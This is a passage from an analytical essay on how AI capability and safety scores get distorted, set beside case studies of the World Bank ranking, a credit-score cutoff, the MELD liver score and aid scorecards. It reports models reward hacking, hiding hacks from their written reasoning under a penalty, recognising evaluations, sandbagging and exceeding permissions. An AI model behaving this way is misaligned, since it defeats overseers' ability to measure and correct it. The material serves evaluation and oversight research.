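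The rules have changed since then. Under an interim policy, LMArena (now Arena) marked scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in, but only if more than ten models had been tested privately at the same time. A broader rule from September 2025, recorded in LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, gives any model that a company first tested anonymously a "preliminary" score until enough people have voted on the public version. The rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) still let developers test several variants, receive the results privately and withdraw a variant before testing finishes. Singh and colleagues had asked for a strict limit, such as three variants at a time, and for the publication of every result. Arena now corrects reasonably well for luck, but outsiders still can't see the results that a developer rejected.

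Selective reporting inflates a composite score more when the developer can choose a different variant for each test. Suppose a composite averages nine benchmarks, each with a random error of 3 points, and a developer has ten equally good variants. Averaging cuts the composite's error to 1 point, so reporting the variant with the best composite score adds about 1.5 points. If the developer can instead report each benchmark from whichever variant did best on it, every benchmark score rises by about 4.6 points, and so does the composite.

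A decision rule should therefore require all results to come from the same version of a model. Even an honest index builder can create a milder form of this problem by taking the highest available result on each benchmark, as Ho and colleagues did for the ECI. This favours models that people have tested more often.

### Training on the test, or on something like it

Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes benchmark questions. It is often accidental, because developers train models on huge amounts of text from the internet, where many benchmarks are public. OpenAI disclosed in its GPT-4 report that several standard benchmarks had got into the training data by mistake, as Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco note in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*. Meta's Llama 2 had a similar problem. Esposito and Zhang expect contamination to affect easy questions most, since these are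 more likely to appear word for word in training data than hard questions that specialists wrote in controlled settings.

The size of the effect is hard to measure in finished models, as Zhu found when nearly every model turned out to be newer than the benchmarks. Singh and colleagues avoided this problem with a controlled experiment in which they trained models with a fixed budget and varied how much of the training data came from Chatbot Arena. Raising that share from zero to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a benchmark based on requests like those on the site, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but helped little on other tasks.

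Training on material like the test is similar to contamination but milder, because the models didn't have to see the test itself. Arena rightly objects that ArenaHard has only 500 requests and uses an AI judge instead of human voters, so the result doesn't show how much a model would gain on the live site. But the ArenaHard result may be more relevant to a regulator than a live-site result, because most components of a composite score are also fixed sets of questions. If ArenaHard were one of ten equally weighted components, the 26-point gain would add 2.6 points to the composite.

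Private testing makes this easier because it gives developers more data from the site. When Cohere ran three variants instead of one, its share of the requests rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Google and OpenAI each received roughly a fifth of the site's data, while 83 open-weight models together received about 30%.

Training can also distort a measure that nobody publishes in a ranking. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to look for reward hacking, which means getting a high mark without doing the task as intended. For example, a model might write a program that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers.

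In one training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for such shortcuts, or hacks, to the model's written reasoning as well. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, open discussion of hacks fell by 61%, measured by how often hacking-related terms appeared, but signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

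Someone reading only the model's written reasoning would have thought the problem had more than halved, when it had grown. Before the penalty, the reasoning was a useful guide because the model usually mentioned what it was doing. Under the penalty, the model could improve its mark by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing about them less, and it ended up writing about them less. This is an example of Goodhart's law within a training run, and it occurred without anyone trying to deceive anyone.

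The run was small and didn't lead to a production model, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere. The explanation is still fairly convincing, because in a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the penalty, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Google's Dragan and Popa (2026) use the accident to explain why the company doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

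Suppose a safety index had averaged two measures, hacking terms in the reasoning and signs of hacking in the solutions, each set to 100 at the start. The first would have ended at 39 and the second at 126, giving an index of 82.5. This would have looked like a 17.5% fall in hacking, even though signs of hacking in the solutions had risen by 26%.

Gasser and colleagues argue that AI models adapt to evaluations without any intermediate step, because benchmark results feed directly into training. This describes Google's accident well, but it is less true of most benchmarks, which affect a model only if its developer trains on them or chooses data and methods with them in mind. In those cases, a regulator can still ask the developer what it did.

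### The test setup

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scores either 100% or 70.3% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive puzzles that come without stated rules or goals. The score depends on the setup of the harness, the software that shows the model the puzzle, carries out its moves and determines what it can remember. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the perfect score required a "provider adapter", a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. The 70.3% comes from the standard setup of ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test.

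The previous model showed an even larger gap. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% with the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) reports 99.9% for the same model with the adapter.

| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | 37.2 points |
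| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 points |

The newer model scored 7.6 points higher than the older one on the standard setup. Changing the setup made about four or five times as much difference, and it can also reverse a ranking. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, which is higher than GPT-6.2 Astra's score on the same setup but lower than Astra's score on an adapted one.

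OpenAI gave the 99.9% figure in its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, as one would expect from a company selling a product. The headline of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, goes too far, since a harness can't solve puzzles without a capable model. Using an adapted setup isn't necessarily gaming, either. If customers use the model through similar software, the higher score may better reflect the performance they will get.

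The figure a regulator should use depends on the decision. To compare developers fairly, it should run every model in the same setup. To find out what a determined criminal could do with a model, it should use the best setup anyone can build, because the criminal could build one too. If ARC-AGI-3 were one of three equally weighted components, a 30-point gap between setups would move the composite by 10 points, enough to take a model from 65 to 75 and across a threshold of 70. A decision rule therefore needs to specify at least the harness, the tools, the reasoning effort, the number of attempts and the spending limit. If it names only the benchmark, whoever runs the test chooses the setup.

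Even careful testers can introduce errors in how they set up a test. Some benchmarks for AI agents use a second model to play a customer. Caban cites a study in which an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Agents did worse on hard tasks with simulated customers than with real people, and better on moderately difficult ones. A regulator that updated its simulator could therefore get a different score for the same agent.

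### When a model recognises a test

A model can also distort its own score by detecting that it is being tested and behaving differently. Gasser and colleagues compare this to Volkswagen, whose engineers wrote software that detected emissions tests and changed how the cars ran during them. An AI developer could do the same, but the researchers think a model could also adapt to test conditions without being told to. They say there is now direct evidence that leading models can recognise evaluations and work out what they are for.

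Some research in this area measures only what a model could do if it tried. *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness*, from Google DeepMind, uses purpose-built tests of whether a model can work out its circumstances and reason about getting around oversight. The safety argument is that a model that fails these tests very likely can't deceive its overseers in real use. Passing shows only that a model has these abilities, not that it would use them to deceive anyone.

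A model's failure on a test is reassuring only if the testers brought out its full ability. Anthropic's (2025) pilot risk report included a test of sandbagging on research tasks, but the company warned that it was not highly confident in its elicitation of the abilities involved.

Observations from ordinary training are better evidence of what models do when nobody has asked them to scheme. OpenAI reports in *Update-aware reasoning in an internal OpenAI model* that one of its models sometimes considered how its actions during training might shape the behaviour of future models. In some cases it avoided behaviour that training could reinforce, and in others it went ahead anyway. It also inferred from its own behaviour what training had rewarded. A model that reasons this way about training could presumably reason similarly about a test, although none of the reported behaviour is sandbagging.

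Dragan and Popa report that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it to do so, but in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. Overall, the evidence that models can recognise tests is much stronger than the evidence that they deliberately fail them. None of these findings shows a leading model routinely hiding its abilities in normal capability evaluations.

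It would be hard to be sure, though, because written reasoning is one of the main places to look for such intentions. In Google's accidental experiment, a model learned to leave its shortcuts out of its reasoning. A model might similarly still suspect that it is being tested but stop writing that down.

Recognising a test could also make a model look safer than it is. OpenAI tested whether models exceed their permissions when given a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. This may well be a real improvement. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheat far less on complex tasks. But a model that behaved well only because it recognised the test would also get a perfect result.

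Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real cases, recognises 80% of safety tests and behaves perfectly whenever it recognises one. Its measured rate of misbehaviour would be 2%, a fifth of the true rate. Averaging ten different tests would still give 2% if the model recognised every kind of test equally often.

### Which errors does averaging remove?

Esposito and Zhang divide a benchmark score into a model's true quality, a systematic bias and random noise. How much of the error averaging removes depends on how far the components share it. If each component's error has standard deviation $\sigma$ and any two errors have correlation $r$, the average of $k$ components has an error with standard deviation

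$$\sigma\sqrt{r+\frac{1-r}{k}}.$$

With $\sigma=5$ points, the results are:

| Components | Independent errors ($r=0$) | Partly shared errors ($r=0.3$) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| 40 | 0.8 | 2.8 |

With a correlation of 0.3, the error never falls below 2.7, however many benchmarks the builder adds.

Lucky results and mistakes in an answer key are mostly independent from one benchmark to the next, so they largely cancel in a composite score. A leaked benchmark consistently biases scores upward, and averaging dilutes that bias but doesn't cancel it. If a leak adds 20 points to one benchmark, it adds 2 points to an average of ten benchmarks and half a point to an average of forty. This works only while the leak is isolated. A developer that trains on everything public on the internet may have included most of the benchmarks in the index.

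Averaging test scores does not reduce a distortion that shifts every score by the same amount. This can happen when a developer deliberately lowers its model's scores on every test to stay below a regulatory threshold, or when a model recognises all the tests and underperforms equally on each. Choosing the best model variant separately for each benchmark has a similar effect, but raises the scores.

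Distortions shared across benchmarks can make an index look more trustworthy. Suppose some developers test their models with a large reasoning budget and others with a small one. The first group's models will tend to score higher on every benchmark, which strengthens the correlations between benchmarks. Factor analysis would then find a stronger common factor, and an index builder could easily mistake part of the difference in budgets for a difference in capability. Caban makes the same point about people or models that grade an agent's work. If they all see the same distorted simulation, their agreement shows only that they share the distortion.

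A regulator can find a shared distortion only by comparing the index with something the distortion doesn't affect. Giving every model the same budget would expose the difference in the last example. New, unpublished questions can expose contamination, but a model that recognises tests may recognise the new ones too. To detect that, the regulator would need evidence of how the model behaves in real use.

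## What happened when other fields decided by a score?

Regulators have little experience of classifying AI models by a composite score, but banks, hospitals and aid agencies have relied on scores for decades. The results are well documented for four of these scores: the World Bank's ranking of business regulations, a credit score that American mortgage lenders use, the score that allocates donated livers in the United States, and the scorecards of an American aid agency. The ranking ended in scandal, while the liver score has been in use for more than twenty years.

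### How the Doing Business ranking worked

The World Bank, an international lender to developing countries, started its annual *Doing Business* reports in 2003. They compared how much time and money companies needed to comply with regulations, eventually in 190 countries. From 2006 they also ranked the countries.

*Doing Business*, an external review for the World Bank (Alfaro, Auerbach and colleagues, 2021), describes how the Bank scored countries. Its staff invented a company, such as a maker of ceramic flowerpots with 60 employees, and asked local lawyers, accountants and officials how long it would take this company to register, pay its taxes or get an electricity connection if it followed every rule. By 2020 the Bank had 41 measurements. It put each on a scale from 0 to 100 by min-max normalisation, averaged them within ten topics, and then averaged the topics. "Paying taxes" had four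 measurements, so each made up 2.5% of a country's total.

The equal weights in the World Bank's Doing Business index still favoured some policies over others. *The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators*, by the Bank's Independent Evaluation Group, reports that 62.5% of the total weight fell on measurements where less is better, such as time, cost and paperwork. Critics feared that countries would compete to cut taxes, so the Bank gave full marks to any total tax rate at or below 26.1% of profits. This removed the reward for cutting further, but Alfaro and colleagues call it an ad hoc compromise.

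The score was also only weakly related to what real companies experienced. The World Bank separately surveyed business owners, and the two measures of the time needed to start a business were almost uncorrelated across countries. Both could be accurate, since the surveys asked slightly different questions and firms often ignore rules or find officials who waive them. But a government could not assume that a better score would make life easier for its businesses. Published research linked most of the topics the score covered to good outcomes such as more lending or less corruption, but nearly all of it compared countries at one point in time. Only one of the cited papers checked whether outcomes improved when a country's score did.

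Many people acted on the ranking, though no law required them to. According to Alfaro and colleagues, 681 World Bank projects, worth $15.5 billion in lending, used the indicators to justify a loan, set its goals or track its progress. Investors paid attention too. In *The Power of Ranking*, Doshi, Kelley and Simmons (2019) gave 150 American investment professionals the same economic facts about an unnamed country but varied its rank. Those who saw a rank of 130 were about one point less willing to recommend investing, on a seven-point scale, than those who saw a rank of 30 or no rank. A rank of 30 did not make them significantly more willing than no rank did, so governments may have had more reason to fear a bad rank than to seek a good one.

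### How governments responded

More than 50 governments set up committees that used the World Bank's Ease of Doing Business indicators to plan reforms. Doshi and colleagues found that between 2007 and 2014 these countries rose 11 places on average, while the others fell 13. They also gained about 1.03 places for each reform, compared with 0.55 elsewhere, which suggests that the committees picked reforms with the ranking in mind. But Doshi and colleagues did not know when each committee had started, and ambitious governments might have climbed without one.

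Some of the change was real, at least in the written rules. In 2002 only 13% of countries required fewer than six procedures to start a business, and by 2014 half of them did. It is hard to tell how much of this the ranking caused, because regulations were already getting lighter. After allowing for the existing trend, Doshi and colleagues found that publishing the full ranking was associated with an extra fall of about 5% in the cost of starting a business and 2% in the number of procedures. Both estimates were only weakly significant, and they found no clear effect on the number of days or the minimum capital.

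India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, made the World Bank's Ease of Doing Business ranking a national goal, promising to take the country from around 130th place to 50th and later to 30th. His government drew up proposals that closely followed the Bank's indicators. India then rose from 130th to 100th in a single year. The Center for Global Development's *Change in World Bank Methodology, Not Reform, Explains India's Rise* attributed most of the jump to changes in the index. The Quint's *Ease of Doing Business India Rankings Due to Changed Methodology* quotes one of the analysts, Justin Sandefur, who estimated that a consistent method would have shown a move from about 119th to 114th.

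A senior World Bank economist, Shanta Devarajan, replied that rankings always depend on what other countries do, that the new method was an improvement, and that India had really reformed. In a further post for the Center for Global Development, Sandefur accepted all three points but said they did not answer the criticism. Sandefur was right, because a better index can still give a false picture of progress if it replaces a worse one partway through the period being compared. The remedy is to recalculate the earlier scores by the new method, but the World Bank sometimes couldn't, because nobody had collected the data it needed at the time. An AI index that adds new benchmarks has the same problem once older models are no longer available to test.

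Governments could also use less honest methods to raise their rank. Alfaro and colleagues report that some countries made minor technical changes to move up with little effort. World Bank staff also named several countries where they believed officials had told the local experts what to answer. Each topic in each country had about seven experts on average, and only one or two in 14% of cases, so a government didn't need to influence many people.

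### The altered data

The best-documented manipulation came from inside the World Bank. In 2020 staff reported irregularities in the *Doing Business* reports published in 2017 and 2019, and the Bank suspended publication. *Data Integrity in the Production Process of the Doing Business Report* (2020), an internal audit, found that 9 of the 15 team members interviewed had felt pressure to manipulate data, and eight admitted that they had done so.

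The Bank then hired the law firm WilmerHale, whose lawyers reviewed 80,000 documents and interviewed more than three dozen people. Their report, *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021), found that the finished Doing Business report put China in 85th place in October 2017, down from 78th. Chinese officials had complained repeatedly about their country's rank, and the Bank was asking its members, including China, to support a capital increase.

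Senior staff considered several ways to raise China's ranking. Adding data from Hong Kong would have lifted China to 70th, but Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, ruled this out for political reasons. Using the better of Beijing's and Shanghai's scores, instead of a weighted average, would have helped other countries too. A few team leaders then looked for entries that were open to "reasonable question" and could be changed without affecting other countries. They altered three, which raised China's score by less than one point out of 100, enough to put it back in 78th place.

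Simeon Djankov, a founder of *Doing Business* who by then directed the work, wanted Jordan removed from the top of the 2019 report's list of most improved countries. A staff member went to Jordan and confirmed its data, so the team raised Saudi Arabia's score until it passed Jordan's. Saudi Arabia was paying the World Bank for advice, some of it about the regulations that the index measured.

The other problem involved Azerbaijan, whose government Djankov suspected of influencing the local experts. He ordered the team not to count three of the country's reforms, although an internal check had confirmed most of the data. This lowered Azerbaijan's score by nearly two points and removed it from the list of top improvers. Djankov told the investigators that the decision was correct and followed an unwritten "Uzbekistan Protocol" for suspicious reforms, but others on the team did not recognise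 any such established rule.

Of the four affected countries, Azerbaijan is the most instructive for a regulator. Anyone who publishes a score needs a way to reject data that look rigged, and Djankov's suspicion may have been reasonable, since other governments did pressure experts. But without a written procedure, outsiders can't tell a justified correction from one motivated by a personal grudge. A regulator will sometimes have to overrule an implausibly low benchmark result, and should decide in advance what evidence it needs and who must approve the decision.

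Ordinary quality control did not prevent the changes. Three reviewers were supposed to approve each entry, but according to the World Bank audit, five of the nine irregular changes that staff later reported had gone through that review. The process was a weak defence against pressure from managers because reviewers feared for their jobs.

### Disputes over the findings and the end of the ranking

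Georgieva, who had since become head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), strongly denied applying undue pressure (BusinessLIVE, *IMF board backs Kristalina Georgieva but US is still wary*, 2021). After interviewing her and the WilmerHale lawyers, the IMF's board concluded that the evidence "did not conclusively demonstrate" that she had played an improper role, and it expressed full confidence in her (Kurtenbach, *IMF backs Kristalina Georgieva after report she had ranking data manipulated*, 2021). Djankov denied any part in revising the 2017 report, but the investigators did not find his denial credible. They found no proof that the Bank's president at the time, Jim Yong Kim, had directly ordered improper changes.

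These disputes are about who was responsible, but the Bank itself accepted that the data had been changed improperly, which matters more for judging the ranking. In *Recent Timeline for the Doing Business Scandal*, Paul Romer argues that the events vindicate an earlier warning about how easily someone could manipulate the ranking. Romer was the Bank's chief economist until January 2018, when he resigned after suggesting that politics had affected Chile's rank and then retracting the remark.

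On 16 September 2021 the World Bank (2021) announced the end of *Doing Business*. Four days later it released a review by Alfaro and colleagues, who had recommended the less drastic step of continuing to collect the data without adding them up or ranking countries. An earlier panel had given the same advice in 2013, but the Bank's management refused because the ranking attracted attention and got governments talking about reform. Management was right about that, but the attention also gave people a reason to cheat for a single point.

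Alfaro and colleagues also wanted the Bank to stop selling advice on how to improve a score it awarded, to publish its experts' anonymised answers, and to set up a permanent outside board to replicate the results before publication. Within two months of the closure, the Bank was planning a replacement. The Bretton Woods Project, a group that monitors the Bank, dismissed this as rebranding in *Death of Doing Business report greatly exaggerated* (2021).

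Business Ready, the successor to Doing Business, appeared in October 2024 and initially covered 50 economies. It surveys companies as well as experts, and it assesses written rules, public services and how things work in practice. It scores these separately and publishes no overall ranking, so the World Bank no longer has a single official rank to protect or sell, although journalists can still add up the scores themselves.

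The parallel with AI is imperfect. Anyone with access to a model can rerun most benchmarks, but outsiders could not rerun *Doing Business* because the Bank never released the experts' answers. Another difference is that the countries being ranked own the World Bank, while AI developers do not own their regulators. But the organisations that test AI models often depend on developers for money or access, and an evaluator that also sold advice on improving scores would have the same conflict of interest as the Bank.

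### The credit score of 620

The *Doing Business* scandal involved false data, but a score can also go wrong when all its data are accurate. Mortgage lenders in the United States rely heavily on the FICO score, which runs from 300 to 850 and uses a borrower's credit history to estimate how likely they are to repay. The company FICO bases about 35% of the score on whether borrowers have paid on time and about 30% on how much they owe. The rest depends on the length of their credit history, their recent applications for credit and their mix of loans.

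In the 1990s Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that buy mortgages from lenders, published research in which about half of all defaults involved borrowers with credit scores below 620. Many lenders came to treat 620 as a dividing line. The New Republic's *Maybe Securitization Didn't Cause the Crisis* describes a big jump in the number of mortgages at that score, although a borrower with 621 is almost the same risk as one with 619. The research gave lenders a reason to be more careful with low scores, but no particular reason to set a cutoff at exactly 620.

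*Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* (Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2010) used this line as a natural experiment. It studied subprime mortgages, which go to borrowers with weaker credit, that lenders had sold to be bundled into securities for investors. Loans just above 620 defaulted 10% to 25% more often than loans just below it, although the higher scores would be expected to mean slightly fewer defaults. If 10 in every 100 borrowers just below the line failed to repay, 11 to 12.5 in every 100 just above it failed to repay.

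Keys and colleagues' explanation is that investors bought loans above 620 more readily. A lender that expects to sell a loan loses little if the borrower later defaults, so it has less reason to ask about the borrower's job or savings than a lender that may have to keep the loan. In support of this, the researchers found the effect only where such "soft" information mattered. The credit score was equally accurate on both sides of 620, but above it lenders did less to find out what the score left out.

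Other economists think lenders adopted the cutoff before investors did. Checking a borrower thoroughly costs about the same whatever the credit score, but it prevents more losses among risky borrowers. Even a lender that keeps all its loans should therefore stop the extra checks above some score, and guidance from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac made 620 an obvious choice. Defaults would then be higher just above 620 than just below it, even if investors had no influence.

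The two accounts make different predictions about loan sales. If investors caused the jump, lenders should sell a larger share of their loans above 620. In a sample of mortgages that met Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's standards, the number of loans and the default rate both jumped at 620, but the share that lenders sold did not. This is strong evidence for the second account in that market. The original study couldn't test this because it covered only loans that lenders had already sold. In *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization* (2012), Keys, Seru and Vig later added loans that banks had kept. They found that, for subprime loans with little paperwork, both the chance of selling a loan and the time it took to sell affected how carefully lenders screened. Each account may well be right about a different part of the market.

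The right policy depends heavily on which explanation is correct. If investors' rule of thumb removed lenders' incentive to be careful, the remedy is to make lenders keep some of the risk. If lenders were sensibly saving money on checks, there may be nothing to fix at 620, because any rule that has lenders stop checking at some score will produce a jump there.

With AI the pattern would be reversed, because the extra checks would come above the threshold. Suppose that models scoring 70 or more get two months of safety testing and that the testing works. Models at 69 may then cause more trouble after release than models at 71. A regulator should take this as a sign that the testing helped, not that the score was worthless. It should worry, though, if developers below the threshold had dropped safety work they used to do voluntarily.

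Economists could compare borrowers whose credit scores were one point apart because millions of people have mortgages and most defaults become visible within a few years. No regulator will have enough AI models, or enough comparable incidents, to do the same for AI.

### Allocating donor livers

More people need a liver transplant than there are donated livers. Until 2002 the American system sorted adults with chronic liver disease into a few urgency categories and, within each category, gave preference to those who had waited longest. The categories depended partly on doctors' judgement of symptoms such as confusion and fluid in the abdomen. Patients generally had to be in intensive care to reach the most urgent category open to them.

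Doctors who wanted to help their own patients could therefore move them into intensive care or describe their symptoms as worse than they were. In 2003 three Chicago hospitals, without admitting wrongdoing, paid to settle federal claims that they had exaggerated patients' conditions. Doctors could also easily exploit waiting time by putting patients on the list long before they needed a transplant.

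On 27 February 2002 the national transplant network switched to the Model for End-Stage Liver Disease, or MELD. Researchers at the Mayo Clinic had developed it to predict survival after a different procedure. It uses three blood tests: bilirubin, which builds up when the liver fails; INR, which measures how slowly blood clots; and creatinine, which indicates how well the kidneys work. With bilirubin and creatinine in milligrams per decilitre, the original formula for allocation was

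$$\text{MELD}=3.78\ln(\text{bilirubin})+11.20\ln(\text{INR})+9.57\ln(\text{creatinine})+6.43.$$

Any result below 1 counts as 1, creatinine above 4 counts as 4, and the total runs from 6 to 40. Because the formula uses logarithms, doubling a given result always adds the same number of points. Doubling creatinine adds 6.6 points, whether it goes from 1 to 2 or from 2 to 4. Within a blood group and area, livers went first to the patients with the highest scores, although patients in a separate category for sudden liver failure still took priority.

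The MELD score predicts death within three months, the outcome that the decision is about. In a study of 3,437 patients on the waiting list, led by the Mayo Clinic's Russell Wiesner, about 2% of those with scores below 10 died within three months, compared with 71% of those with a score of 40. When a patient who died within three months was compared with one who did not, the patient who died had the higher MELD score 83% of the time. For the older scale of symptoms, the figure was 76%.

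In the first year under the new score, new registrations on the waiting list fell by about 12%, mainly because listing early no longer brought any advantage. Deaths on the list fell by about 3.5%, and patients survived transplants as well as before, although the recipients were sicker. The number of transplants also rose by about 10%, so the new score may not account for all of the fall in deaths.

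The evidence on gaming is clearer. The economist Jason Snyder found that transplant patients' use of intensive care dropped after the change, and dropped most where several transplant centres competed for the same livers. One would expect this if some centres had used intensive care to move patients up the list.

Blood tests are harder to exaggerate than symptoms, but people can still falsify them. Germany adopted MELD in 2006. In 2012, investigators found that doctors at several hospitals had falsely reported patients as being on dialysis, which automatically gave a patient the maximum for creatinine.

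### Revisions and exceptions

Because the waiting list produces thousands of outcomes a year, researchers could find problems with the score. In 2005, a team led by Robert Merion found that patients with low scores were more likely to die within a year if they had a transplant than if they waited. That year the network began to offer livers to patients with scores of at least 15 across a wider region before offering them to local patients with lower scores.

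Other mistakes concerned the formula. The score underestimated the risk for patients with low sodium in their blood. Researchers showed this convincingly in 2008, but the network added sodium to the formula only in 2016. The score also underestimated the risk for women, who tend to have less muscle and therefore less creatinine for the same degree of kidney disease. In 2023 a revision called MELD 3.0 added a fifth blood test, for the protein albumin, and gave women extra points to correct the bias. Correcting this known bias took more than twenty years, even with excellent data.

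Some patients have urgent needs that blood tests don't show. People with liver cancer may have nearly normal results, but if they wait too long the tumour can grow until a transplant is no longer worthwhile. The network therefore gave them "exception points" that raised their scores, at first to 24 for small tumours and 29 for larger ones. This was too generous, and the share of transplants that went to patients with liver cancer rose from about 7% to 22% within a year. The network cut the points in 2003 and again in 2004.

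For less common conditions, doctors could ask a regional review board for exception points. This reintroduced some of the discretion that MELD had removed, and the boards differed considerably in how many requests they approved. In 2019 a single national board replaced them. For most standard exceptions, the new rules set a patient's score three points below the typical score of recent recipients in the area.

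MELD still gives doctors less discretion than the old categories did, because an exception requires a stated reason and a decision by people outside the patient's hospital. This is a good example for an AI regulator that wants a firm rule but knows its score will miss some dangers. A developer or the regulator's own staff could argue that a particular model poses more or less risk than its score suggests, and a separate panel could decide and publish its reasons. The experience with liver cancer suggests the regulator should also count the exceptions, since they can grow to a large share of decisions unnoticed.

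The comparison with liver disease is limited because developers can train a model on a benchmark, and patients can't prepare for a blood test in that way. Liver disease also works much the same way from year to year, so past deaths are a good guide to future ones. But the relationship between benchmark scores and harm may change from last year's models to this year's.

### The Millennium Challenge Corporation's scorecards

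The Millennium Challenge Corporation, an American aid agency that Congress created in 2004, uses scores to choose which countries it will consider for grants, which are often worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Its founders wanted to reward poor countries that were already well governed, instead of giving aid to political allies.

The version of the scorecard that the agency introduced in late 2011 had 20 indicators in three groups: ruling justly, investing in people, and economic freedom. They included civil liberties, immunisation rates and inflation. On most indicators, a country passed if it did better than the median for countries with similar incomes. To pass overall, it had to pass at least half of the 20, including control of corruption and either political rights or civil liberties.

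Unlike an average, this rule gives a country no extra credit for passing an indicator by a wide margin, and excellent health care can't make up for failing on corruption. But counting passes leaves many countries close to a threshold. Under a median rule, roughly half of the countries fail each indicator however much they all improve, and a country can fail because others did better. The corruption indicator also has a large margin of error, so a country near the median may pass one year and fail the next without any real change.

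Passing does not guarantee a grant. The agency's board, which includes the Secretary of State, also considers the chance to reduce poverty, the money available and evidence the indicators do not capture. In 2004 it selected Georgia, which had failed on corruption. The data predated a new government that had just taken office and begun a campaign against corruption. This was a sensible use of discretion, but Georgia was also an American ally, so a sceptic could see the choice as the favouritism the scorecard was supposed to prevent.

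Governments responded, but it is uncertain how strongly. Doug Johnson and Tristan Zajonc compared countries that could qualify with others that could not, and found in 2006 that the first group improved on about 25% more of the indicators after the programme began. Hannes Öhler, Peter Nunnenkamp and Axel Dreher later found that eligible countries reduced corruption soon after the announcement, but that the effect weakened as governments became less certain of a reward. Governments may therefore have less reason to reform when a board has wide discretion, because they can't be sure they will receive money if they pass the test.

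This incentive is also hard to separate from others. Doshi and colleagues note that the agency used some of the *Doing Business* indicators, including the one on starting a business. A government that simplified registration might have wanted a grant, a better rank or both. Because the agency used these indicators, false *Doing Business* data could also have affected its aid decisions. There is little evidence of outright cheating on the scorecards. Most of the governance indicators came from outside experts, and governments had more influence over figures they reported themselves, such as health spending.

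An AI regulator could copy the separate minimum for corruption by setting one for, say, protection against model theft, so that good results elsewhere couldn't make up for failing it. But aid is a reward, and countries that fail can do without it. A developer that fails a safety rule faces consequences it can't opt out of, so it has a stronger motive to dispute or manipulate the result.

### Comparing the four

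| | Doing Business | 620 credit score | MELD | Millennium Challenge scorecards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplied the data | Local experts and officials, with staff settling disagreements | Banks and other creditors | Hospitals, from blood tests | Outside organisations, partly from government figures |
| Could anyone check the outcomes? | Only loosely, through surveys of firms | Yes, from defaults within a few years | Yes, from deaths within months | Only slowly, with many other influences |
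| How fast the rule changed | Often, sometimes weeks before publication | Slowly, as nobody was in charge of it | Exceptions within a year, the formula after 14 and 21 years | New medians every year, a major redesign after 7 |
| Who could override it | Senior managers, in secret | Each lender | Review boards, for stated reasons | The agency's board, in public |

Revising a score often did not in itself make it better. *Doing Business* changed its method more often than MELD did, but some of its late changes were responses to pressure over countries' rankings, whereas MELD's changes followed evidence about which patients died. All four also left room for human judgement, which did the most damage where managers could change the inputs and then publish the result as if it were a measurement. It did much less damage where a board left the score unchanged and openly made a different decision.

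AI capability scores have better data than *Doing Business* had, because outsiders can repeat many of the tests. But they are much harder than MELD to check against outcomes, because the disasters that regulators most want to prevent are rare or have never happened. The Independent Evaluation Group recommends that any successor to *Doing Business* have regular, predictable updates that strengthen its links to important outcomes. For AI, a regulator would first have to choose outcomes that happen often enough to measure, such as successful break-ins during supervised tests or serious faults that specialists find after a model has passed.

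## Should a score trigger action or prompt human judgement?

Almost everyone in this dispute wants AI developers to test their models and choose thresholds in advance. They disagree about what should happen when a model crosses a threshold. A mandate requires a fixed action, such as halting training, while a signal leaves the decision to human reviewers. Supporters of mandates mainly distrust the reviewers, while supporters of signals mainly distrust the score.

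### The case for mandates

Developers often have to decide whether to delay a model when it is nearly finished, customers are waiting and competitors have something similar. Arguments for going ahead tend to seem stronger at that point than they would have a year earlier. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) on balance favour using thresholds as signals for human judgement, but they accept that a preset limit helps with this problem. A company that has set one is more likely to act on its own results and less able to talk itself into accepting whatever level of risk it faces.

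In September 2026 OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the company's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, as later writing that this came "at a real competitive cost". A company that promised in advance to stop can point to the promise when investors complain, instead of having to argue for each pause as it would if it relied on judgement.

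Outsiders can also check a mandate more easily than a signal, because they only need to know whether the score crossed the threshold and whether the developer stopped. With a signal, they can find out that a review took place, but a careful review that found nothing looks much like a careless one from outside.

### Formulas and experts

Another argument for mandates is that people overrate expert judgement. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared two ways of using the facts of a case to predict, for example, whether a prisoner would reoffend. A professional could judge the facts, or a clerk could put them into a formula. Meehl found roughly twenty such comparisons, and the formula did at least as well in nearly all of them.

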